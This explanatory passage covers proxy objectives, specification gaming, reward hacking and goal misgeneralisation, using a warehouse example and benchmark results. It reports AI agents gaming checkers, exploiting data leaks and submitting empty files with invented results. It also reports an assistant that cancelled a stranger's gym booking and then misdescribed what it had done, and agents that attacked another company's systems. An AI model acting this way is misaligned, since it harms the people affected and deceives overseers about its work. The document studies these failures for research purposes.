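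Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the staff example, we could multiply the three numbers of hours instead of adding their logarithms. The product ranks every division of the day in the same order but cannot fall below zero. The four rows of the table would then score 30.25, 64, 32 and 2.75, and maximising stock hours would be as bad an idea as before.

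Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some feature omitted from the objective starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse for the owner than the starting state. Theorem 1 implies that the agent drives the feature to its minimum, so the owner ends up worse off. The owner only needs to be able to rank outcomes, so nobody has to assign safety a numerical value.

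Safety checks meet the condition if their minimum is half an hour, because even the best division of the other 11.5 hours gives a true value of only 2.81, compared with 3.41 at the start. They do not meet it if their minimum is two hours, because spending 5 hours each on stock and delivery would give 3.91. The true value can still fall when the condition is not met. If delivery and checks each have a minimum of 1.5 hours, neither meets the condition, but the agent still ends up spending 9 hours on stock, which lowers the true value to 3.01.

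Neth also resolves a mismatch between the model and the original warehouse. In the model, the proxy covers part of what the owner values, but the warehouse owner does not value stock for itself and pays to hold it. Theorem 1 still applies because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with the features it includes. The warehouse objective omits deliveries, and an agent that controls dispatch does reduce them to their minimum of zero.

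### Useful proxies and limited optimisation

All of these results about harm concern where optimisation ends, not how quickly an agent gets there. An agent that moved three hours to stock work and then stopped would have produced the best possible day, so a limited agent with a crude proxy may serve the owner well.

Neth agrees that proxies often help in the short run, and that measuring the true goal can take more resources than it is worth. He suggests comparing two losses. The ideal loss is how much worse the state that maximises the proxy is than the best feasible state, and the actual loss is how much worse it is than the starting state. In the staff example, a half-hour minimum gives an ideal loss of 3.15 and an actual loss of 2.40. A two-hour minimum gives 0.69 and −0.06, and the negative actual loss means that maximising the proxy is a small improvement on the starting state. Finding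 and maximising the true goal is worthwhile if the resources it takes are worth no more than the ideal loss.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes even with a flawed objective. However, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes is dangerous unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. These conclusions depend on the model's conditions, including that the vast majority of outcomes are nearly worthless.

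In practice, it is hard for the owner to know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. In the staff example, we know to stop at 4 hours only because we have the formula for true value, and an owner who had that formula could have used it as the objective.

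Neth considers a simpler rule, which is to switch the agent off when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. The owner would only have to notice whether true value was rising or falling, not measure it. But even that can be hard to see, because injuries from skipped safety checks may come months later, and a bad month may be a supplier's fault. The agent must also allow the owner to switch it off.

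### Revising the objective and protecting the rest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The simpler is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted values fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. If an agent starts from the first row of the staff table and can move time only between stock and delivery, it would give each 3.25 hours and leave checks at 5.5. This would raise true value from 3.41 to 4.06.

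If the objective includes only stock, however, this agent can do nothing, because all 12 hours are already in use. It also has to identify what to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

The other remedy is to revise the objective as conditions change. This does not protect against the worst possible agent, which might give up hours of safety checks for one more second of stock work, so the owner's only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. The owner should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Near the current state, any increase in the proxy then also increases utility.

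Stock work is the most sensitive activity at the start of the staff example, so an owner who can name only one activity should name stock, check often, and withdraw the objective at 4 hours. The agent must also work slowly enough for the owner to react.

Combining the remedies leads to the best state. The owner repeatedly picks the most and least sensitive activities, and the agent divides time between those two while leaving the third alone. From a bad start of 8 hours of stock, 3 of delivery and 1 of checks, it goes like this:

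| Step | Stock | Delivery | Checks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.18 |
| Trade stock for checks | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.11 |
| Trade checks for delivery | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.15 |

Further steps bring the owner as close as they like to 4 hours each and 4.16.

Neth objects that this requires knowledge the owner lacks, which is why the owner used a proxy. To choose the right pair, the owner must be able to measure every activity and know how much an extra hour of each is worth. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. Using several proxies at once can also help, though they may all miss the same unmeasured thing.

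### Reading the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, change how the agent interprets its objective. The agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good results in the training environment:

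$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ and $w^*$ are the weights that the stated and true rewards give to features such as stock and deliveries, $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ is the features of a course of events $\xi$, and $\beta$ measures how well the designer chooses rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate for the true reward. If two candidates would have produced the same behaviour in training, the stated reward gives no reason to favour either.

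Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested what happens when a reward leaves something out, using a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it, even without a lava detector. The task was much harder for all the robots when a program first sorted each square into the three familiar types, because the program could label lava as a target.

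Suppose the warehouse owner wrote "maximise stock" when staff dispatched every order, and later puts the agent in charge of dispatch. In the old arrangement, 10 units left each day whatever the agent did. A reward of 1 per unit in stock would have led to the same behaviour as that reward plus 20 per delivery, so the agent should take both possibilities seriously:

| Policy | Stock only | Stock plus 20 per delivery |
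|---|---|---|
| Refill to 100 each morning, ship 10 | 90 | 290 |
| Keep 100 in stock, ship nothing | 100 | 100 |

A cautious agent that chooses the action with the best worst case would ship nothing, because the worst case is 90 for shipping and 100 for withholding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards have no natural zero and need a reference point. Among those they tried, the behaviour from training worked best. Measured against that behaviour, shipping scores 0 under both rewards, while withholding scores +10 under one and −190 under the other, so the cautious agent keeps shipping.

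An agent using inverse reward design would probably still keep 90 units overnight. Inverse reward design assumes that the stated objective worked well in the conditions the owner wrote it for, but this objective was already leading the agent to waste 0.9 a day on storage in those conditions. The method is much less help with a mistake like this, which was there from the start, than with harms that appear only in new conditions.

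Caution also has a drawback, since the agent avoids unfamiliar things that are good as well as those that are bad. And it can infer a concern for safety only if at least one of its candidate rewards includes safety. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows the true reward to come from a different set than the stated one, but the agent still needs a prior probability for each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the agent's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding when to ask the designer. The warehouse agent could ask before it holds back its first order.

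## Specification gaming: meeting the measure without doing the task

An agent that holds back an order to keep its stock count high does what its objective rewards, but in a way its owner didn't intend. Researchers call this specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking.

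In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, instead of stacking it.

### Four ways to a high count

The definition is harder to apply to the warehouse. Suppose the agent's score is the number in the stock record, which a scanner updates each night by counting the boxes on the shelves. Demand and costs are the same as in the first warehouse table, and empty boxes cost nothing.

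| What the agent does | Recorded stock | Goods on the shelves at night | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refills to 100 each morning, ships 10 | 90 | 90 | 9.1 |
| Keeps 100 in stock, ships nothing | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Buys and ships 10, fills the shelves with empty boxes at night | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Buys and ships 10, types a number into the record | any number | 0 | 10 |

The agent that refills the warehouse and ships every order is following a bad instruction, not exploiting a loophole. The owner asked for stock, so the waste is predictable.

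Refusing to ship also produces real stock, and more of it. But this agent exploits the owner's assumption that orders will go out regardless of the objective. Krakovna and colleagues note that such assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer. It is reasonable to say that gaming begins here. Someone could reply that the agent has only obeyed the same instruction more thoroughly, and it does end up with more stock, 100 rather than 90.

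With the empty boxes, the agent still raises the scanner's count, but it no longer increases what the owner would have meant by "units in stock". Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

An agent that edits the record also bypasses the scanner. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. Every objective has a physical form, such as a file on a computer, and an agent that acts in the real world may be able to change it. Once it has, nothing that happens to the goods affects the score, so the agent in the table would score just as well if it stopped shipping.

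The two most blatant tricks in the table leave the owner better off than honest refilling does, at least while demand is steady and nobody relies on the record, so gaming the measure is not always harmful. "The intended outcome" is also ambiguous, because the owner wanted goods on the shelves when writing the objective but wants deliveries from the business as a whole. Empty boxes leave the shelves without goods but don't affect deliveries, whereas an agent that refuses to ship keeps goods on the shelves by ending deliveries.

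### Why the border is disputed

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. They put Move 37 at the good end. The Go program AlphaGo played this move, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The flipped Lego block is at the bad end, though an algorithm needs the same ingenuity to find either solution.

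Whether an exploit counts as a success also depends on the designer's purpose. A researcher using a video game to test how well a learning algorithm can raise a score may count it as one, but someone who needs the blocks stacked will count it as a failure. In both cases the stated objective falls short, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct.

Later authors draw the line in different places. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that target a reward or a measuring mechanism, and treats specification gaming as the broader term. On that usage, the empty boxes and the edited record are reward hacking, but the refusal to ship is not. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, go much further the other way. They tell their judges to include ordinary optimisation that ends up serving a flawed proxy, even if the agent exploited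 nothing deliberately. By that standard, the obedient agent that refills to 100 could count too, as could the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. (Skalse and colleagues' term "hackable" is different again, because it describes a proxy and not what an agent does.)

### Would a capable system know what the owner meant?

A human manager told to maximise stock would assume that customers should still get their parcels. A modern language model has presumably learned this too from the many texts about warehouses in its training data, so one might expect gaming to disappear as systems become more capable.

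Knowing what the owner meant does not give an agent a reason to act on it. If training rewards the recorded count, an agent that understands the owner perfectly still scores higher by holding back orders. Greater skill can make the problem worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found this pattern in logic puzzles. Each puzzle described some trains and asked for a general rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An automatic checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked again, since a list of the old names would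 fail where a general rule would still work.

Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, whose developers had used reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, submitted lists that passed the first check and failed the second. Models from the GPT-4 family and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. All the models together took 40 of these shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In one answer, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule.

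Helff and colleagues conclude that the models did not misunderstand the task. Final answers cannot prove what a model understood, but extra thinking should clear up a misunderstanding, and here it had the opposite effect. Their training experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained two identical models in the same way, changing only the checker. The model with the lenient checker increasingly earned reward for answers that failed after renaming, while the model whose checker renamed the trains did not. These results come from a single type of puzzle, so they may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

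### How often agents take a shortcut

Prasad and colleagues measured how often AI agents game a score when they could also work honestly. Their benchmark, BaitBench, gives an agent a prediction problem with a shortcut in the data. The agent writes a program and tries to improve its score on a public test, which it can run as often as it likes. A hidden test without the shortcut then shows whether the improvement was real.

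One of the three tasks is easy to restate for the warehouse. Suppose the program has to predict the size $y$ of an order from customer $e$:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 facts about the customer, $\beta$ is the weight of each fact, and $b_e$ is a quirk of that customer that the facts don't capture. Because the same customers appear in the training data and the public test, the program can look up each customer's past orders and average them. This doesn't work on the hidden test, which has only new customers. In another task, the training data contains near-copies of the test cases, along with their answers. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% without cheating.

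Seven agents attempted 180 runs each. Two AI models judged the results and classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Kimi's figure is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Rates also varied widely by type of task. They were 82.5% for the customer look-up, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips.

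In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule warning against such leaks, duplicates and overlaps. This lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro went up from 51.1% to 59.4%. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but this made no difference.

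The runs with the warning are better evidence of gaming, because in them averaging a customer's past orders breaks an explicit rule. Without the warning, agents were told to get the lowest error and not to use the test answers, but no rule forbade averaging. An agent that averaged orders in those runs resembles the one that fills the warehouse because the owner asked for stock.

Prasad and colleagues write that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. A further AI judge examined the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking and found signs of awareness in at least 88% of them for six of the seven agents. However, an agent can notice a shortcut without thinking it improper. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and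 34.7%.

### Lower rates in a different test

Exploit rates were much lower on Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, ranging from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The tasks resemble ordinary office computing, such as cleaning data or searching server logs, and each can be solved without an exploit. Thaman scores each run separately for correctness and exploits, so a run that used an exploit can still be scored as correct.

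In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that the task description had not mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model. The agent read the program that would check its submission, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

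Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the most. Thaman compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Thaman acknowledges that their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

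Skill alone does not explain the exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of their tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3's exploit rate was 11.8%. The objection about capable systems is partly right, because a capable model can behave as the user intended if its training encourages that.

This restraint may weaken as the work gets harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks that required more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts, and all 13 models took the shortcuts more often. The rate reached 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive on their own. Thaman attributes the rise across models to agents cheating when cheating is simpler than the honest solution.

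Thaman made the shortcuts harder to use by restricting access to files and making the checks stricter. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Similar changes in the warehouse would be to keep the stock record where the agent cannot write to it and to weigh boxes as well as count them.

The two benchmarks don't show that newer models cheat more, because they have no models in common and count different things. Thaman's classifier looks for specific acts, such as reading hidden answers or altering a checker. BaitBench's judges can also count a submission just because it does well on the public test and badly on the hidden one.

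The incentives also differ. An honest agent can get full marks in Thaman's tasks, so cheating mainly saves effort. In the customer look-up task, an honest agent cannot recover $b_e$, so it has to accept a worse score if it refuses the shortcut. Similarly, a warehouse agent that ships every order ends up with a lower count.

### Gaming or honest mistake?

An agent may also score higher than its work deserves because of ordinary error. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test to distinguish such errors from specification gaming, using a task similar to the warehouse example. An agent has to reconcile customer orders with delivery records. For each order on a required list, it must record what happened and how much arrived, and cite the right evidence. Its visible score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete.

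The agent can raise this score without doing the work. It can mark an order complete without reconciling it, or remove an unfinished order from the report so that the order no longer counts. A separate program, which the agent cannot see, calculates the share of required orders that are correct. The score gap is the visible score minus that share.

The gap alone does not reveal gaming. Kezendirane shows this with three scripted runs, each with six required orders:

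| What the agent did | Visible score | Correct share | Gap | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciled all six but made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reconciled three, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconciled three, removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the score after a counterfactual repair. A program replays the agent's actions and looks for either kind of manipulation. If it finds one, it undoes the manipulation in the final state, changes nothing else and recalculates the score. Clearing the three unsupported marks leaves three complete orders out of six, or 0.5. Restoring the three missing orders gives the same result. The agent that made honest mistakes manipulated nothing, so its score stays at 1.0. Kezendirane counts a manipulation as successful only if the repair lowers the score.

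In the main experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 60 runs with four required orders and no encouragement to cheat. It attempted a manipulation in 14 runs, and 12 of those attempts raised its score. In another 29 runs, an honest failure left the score too high. If an owner had treated every inflated score as cheating, most of the accusations would have been wrong.

The same method sorts the warehouse cases fairly well. If the owner excludes the empty boxes, the count drops from 100 to 0. If the agent sends out the 10 units it held back that day, the count drops to 90. The agent that only refilled the shelves has nothing to undo. But the owner must first decide that holding back orders is a manipulation, which was the disputed question.

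The repair also cannot show whether the agent intended to cheat. The agent solved only two of ten tasks in a version without opportunities to cheat, so it may have marked some orders complete out of confusion, as Kezendirane acknowledges. A single independent researcher conducted the study using one artificial task, and 14 attempts are too few for precise estimates. A different small model, tested on a modified version, attempted one of the two manipulations in only 4 of 288 submitted runs.

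### The gym class and Hugging Face

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man had asked his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The assistant found that the booking software did not enforce its own time limit, and booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, he then asked whether it could move him to the top of a waiting list. The assistant removed the person in first place, which moved the man from fourth to third. It told him it had been testing whether the software would let one user cancel another's place. He told it to undo the removal, but it could not.

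Axios's *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the incident as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The story is based on the account of the user, whom Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* identifies only as Andrew. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, issued a notice the next day that links the incident to specification gaming, because the assistant carried out the request in a way the user had not approved (ASD, 2026).

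The label fits the early booking better than the waiting list. The user asked for the top of the list but moved up only one place, so the assistant did not fully meet even the literal request. The move also harmed a stranger whose interests the request did not mention. In that respect, the waiting-list case is more like the omitted safety checks in the staff example than the empty boxes.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calls this an extreme example of specification gaming, because the agents pursued a measurable objective and defeated the purpose of the test.

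### Reviewing what the agent does

Zhu doubts that more rules will be enough. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have helped the stranger at the gym, but nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. He argues that a bad plan is much easier to recognise once it is written down, and suggests that a person or another AI system inspect the plan before the agent acts. ASD likewise recommends that people review and approve their agents' actions, particularly when those actions may affect other users or outside services.

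Kezendirane's experiments give some idea of how well an AI reviewer might do, although the reviewers read records of finished runs, not plans. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed 60 runs, which included 14 manipulation attempts and 35 honest failures. With one prompt it caught 4 of the attempts and flagged no honest failures, and with another it caught 13 but wrongly flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. A simple program that checked for the two known manipulations caught all 14 and also wrongly flagged one.

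Kezendirane held back one trick that the program had no rule for, in which the agent adds extra orders to the report and completes those. An agent that has completed two of its four required orders scores 0.5, but if it adds two extra orders and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs of this kind. Gemini's explanations usually mentioned the extra work, but it flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The smaller model flagged all 25 when it had the full record of actions, but its stated reason, that the agent had removed required orders, was wrong.

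## Goal misgeneralisation: a correct reward and a wrong learned goal

Even when the reward has no loopholes, a warehouse agent can fill the shelves with goods that nobody ordered. Suppose the owner gives the agent a reward of 1 for each order that reaches the customer undamaged, with nobody hurt on the way, and no reward for stock. Storage is free, so the reward leaves out nothing the owner cares about. The agent can still learn to gather stock if doing so was part of every successful day in training.

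### How a reward for deliveries can produce a hoarder

The agent works 12 hours a day. Each hour, it can either bring in one unit from the suppliers' dock or ship one unit to a waiting customer. Unfilled orders lapse at closing time, and staff send unsold goods back, so every day starts with empty shelves.

In training, 10 customers are waiting each day, but the suppliers have only 5 units. When the owner deploys the agent, there are 10 units on the dock and only 5 orders.

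| Policy | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in what the orders need, then ship | 5 brought in, 5 delivered | 5 brought in, 5 delivered |
| Bring in everything on the dock, then ship | 5 brought in, 5 delivered | 10 brought in, 2 delivered |

During training, the two policies take the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. After deployment, an agent with the second policy spends ten hours at the dock and has only two left for customers. It loses three deliveries a day, although every reward it received was correct.

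### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new conditions earns low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They call the training reward the intended objective, $R$, and the reward the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective, $R'$.

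To make "acts capably" exact, they ask which of two explanations makes the agent's behaviour more probable. One is that the behaviour comes from an agent with some goal. The other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed set of reactions with no goal behind it. For a record of behaviour $\tau$, the two probabilities are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

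where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal $R$ or device $d$. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new conditions is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on scripted routes through a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a route that led straight to where the target used to be, and 0.07 to a route that wandered at random until it met a memorised path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard.

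Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system, with or without a reward. A system is capable of a task if a little extra training or prompting is enough to make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation then has three parts in the new conditions:

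- The system is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues add the first part to the definition by Langosco and colleagues. They count the result as a capability failure if the system could not achieve the intended goal even after a little tuning. The warehouse agent meets all three parts because it can ship orders, fills only two of five, and clears the dock perfectly.

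One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The capability failure occurred when the agent received its view upside down and got stuck near the top of the map. The goal misgeneralisation occurred when its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the partner past every obstacle and lost more and more reward.

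An agent that does nothing there usually scores 0 or 1, so the agent that competently pursued the wrong goal did much worse than one that did nothing. For this reason, people usually treat goal misgeneralisation as more dangerous than a loss of capability, but it is not always worse. If new shelf labels confused the warehouse agent so badly that it shipped nothing, the owner would lose five deliveries a day, compared with three when the agent hoards stock.

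### When a wrong goal can form

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change, since otherwise it would just fail. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. An agent trained on many layouts of dock and shelf will cope with a new one, and in a warehouse that is always short of goods, bringing in more stock always helps deliveries.

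Even when both conditions hold, the agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training method, meaning their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have an advantage when it is simpler than the intended goal or comes up more often. Stock comes up more often than deliveries, because the agent can bring in a unit in the first hour of the day but cannot make a delivery until there is something to ship.

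Shah and colleagues built a small game in which an agent kept collecting shields after they had stopped being useful. The agent gained a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, did not make this mistake.

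The agent in that game caused the distribution shift itself by getting rid of the monsters, though the rules were the same in training and testing. A warehouse agent trained during a backlog of orders could cause a similar shift by clearing the backlog.

### Keys, chests and a coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. They used neural networks that learned simple video games from the pixels on the screen.

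Their Keys and Chests game most closely resembles the warehouse. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, so keys correspond to stock and chests to orders. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in testing.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The surplus keys brought no reward, and collecting them delayed opening the chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Occasionally the picture of its own keys in the corner of the screen distracted the agent, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those.

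But this agent still opened chests. Opening a chest used up a key, so an agent whose only goal was to hold keys would never have opened any. The result is therefore better evidence for the hoarder in the table above, which serves its customers late and incompletely, than for an agent that keeps 100 units and ships nothing.

The difference matters if goods stay in the building overnight. With room for 100 units, the hoarder adds 8 a day to its stock and fills the building by the end of day 13. From day 14 it delivers all 5 orders each day, because each shipment makes room for another unit. The owner has lost 37 deliveries by then and loses no more, though a real owner would keep paying for storage. An agent that refused to part with its stock, by contrast, would never deliver anything.

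In CoinRun, another of the games, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

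A count of successes can hide this kind of failure. In a version of *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the agent got had been in its way.

### Days that give the hoarder away

The 2% result suggests that including a few quiet days in the warehouse agent's training could prevent the problem. But the owner may not know in advance which days will matter, and a few may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that automatically searches for such situations.

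They call each variation of the environment a level, written $\theta$. In the warehouse, a level is a day with a certain number of units and orders. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde{R}$ be a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

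$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true score.

In the warehouse, suppose the true score is the fraction of fillable orders that the agent fills, so a perfect day scores 1. Suppose the hoarder's proxy gives 2 points for each unit the agent brings in and 1 for each delivery. On a busy day, with 5 units and 10 orders, the agent maximises the proxy by bringing in and delivering all 5 units, which also earns a true score of 1. On a quiet day, with 10 units and 5 orders, it maximises the proxy by bringing in 10 units and delivering 2, for a proxy score of 22 but a true score of only 0.4. A quiet day is therefore distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.6.

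Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Theorem 1 concerns a mix in which a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels in use is. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of the policies that training may stop at is ideal for the proxy in use and satisfies

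$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the mix of levels in use. The proof is short. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose one training day in 100 is quiet. Over 100 days, the hoarder delivers 497 orders and a perfect agent delivers 500. The hoarder's average score is 0.994, so it passes if training accepts any agent within 0.01 of the best score. If 90 of every 100 days are quiet once the agent is in use, it delivers only 230 of 500 orders. By the theorem, the average score does not rule out the hoarder, though training may not produce it.

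Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the average with regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on the same level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the mix of levels that gives the current policy the most regret, and training tries to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. Against the hoarder, the adversary would choose only quiet days. Regret would rise from 0.006 to 0.6, and the hoarder would deliver 200 of 500 orders over 100 days. A training process that tolerated a regret of at most 0.01 would therefore have to continue.

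Theorem 2 makes the same point for every proxy and every shift. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

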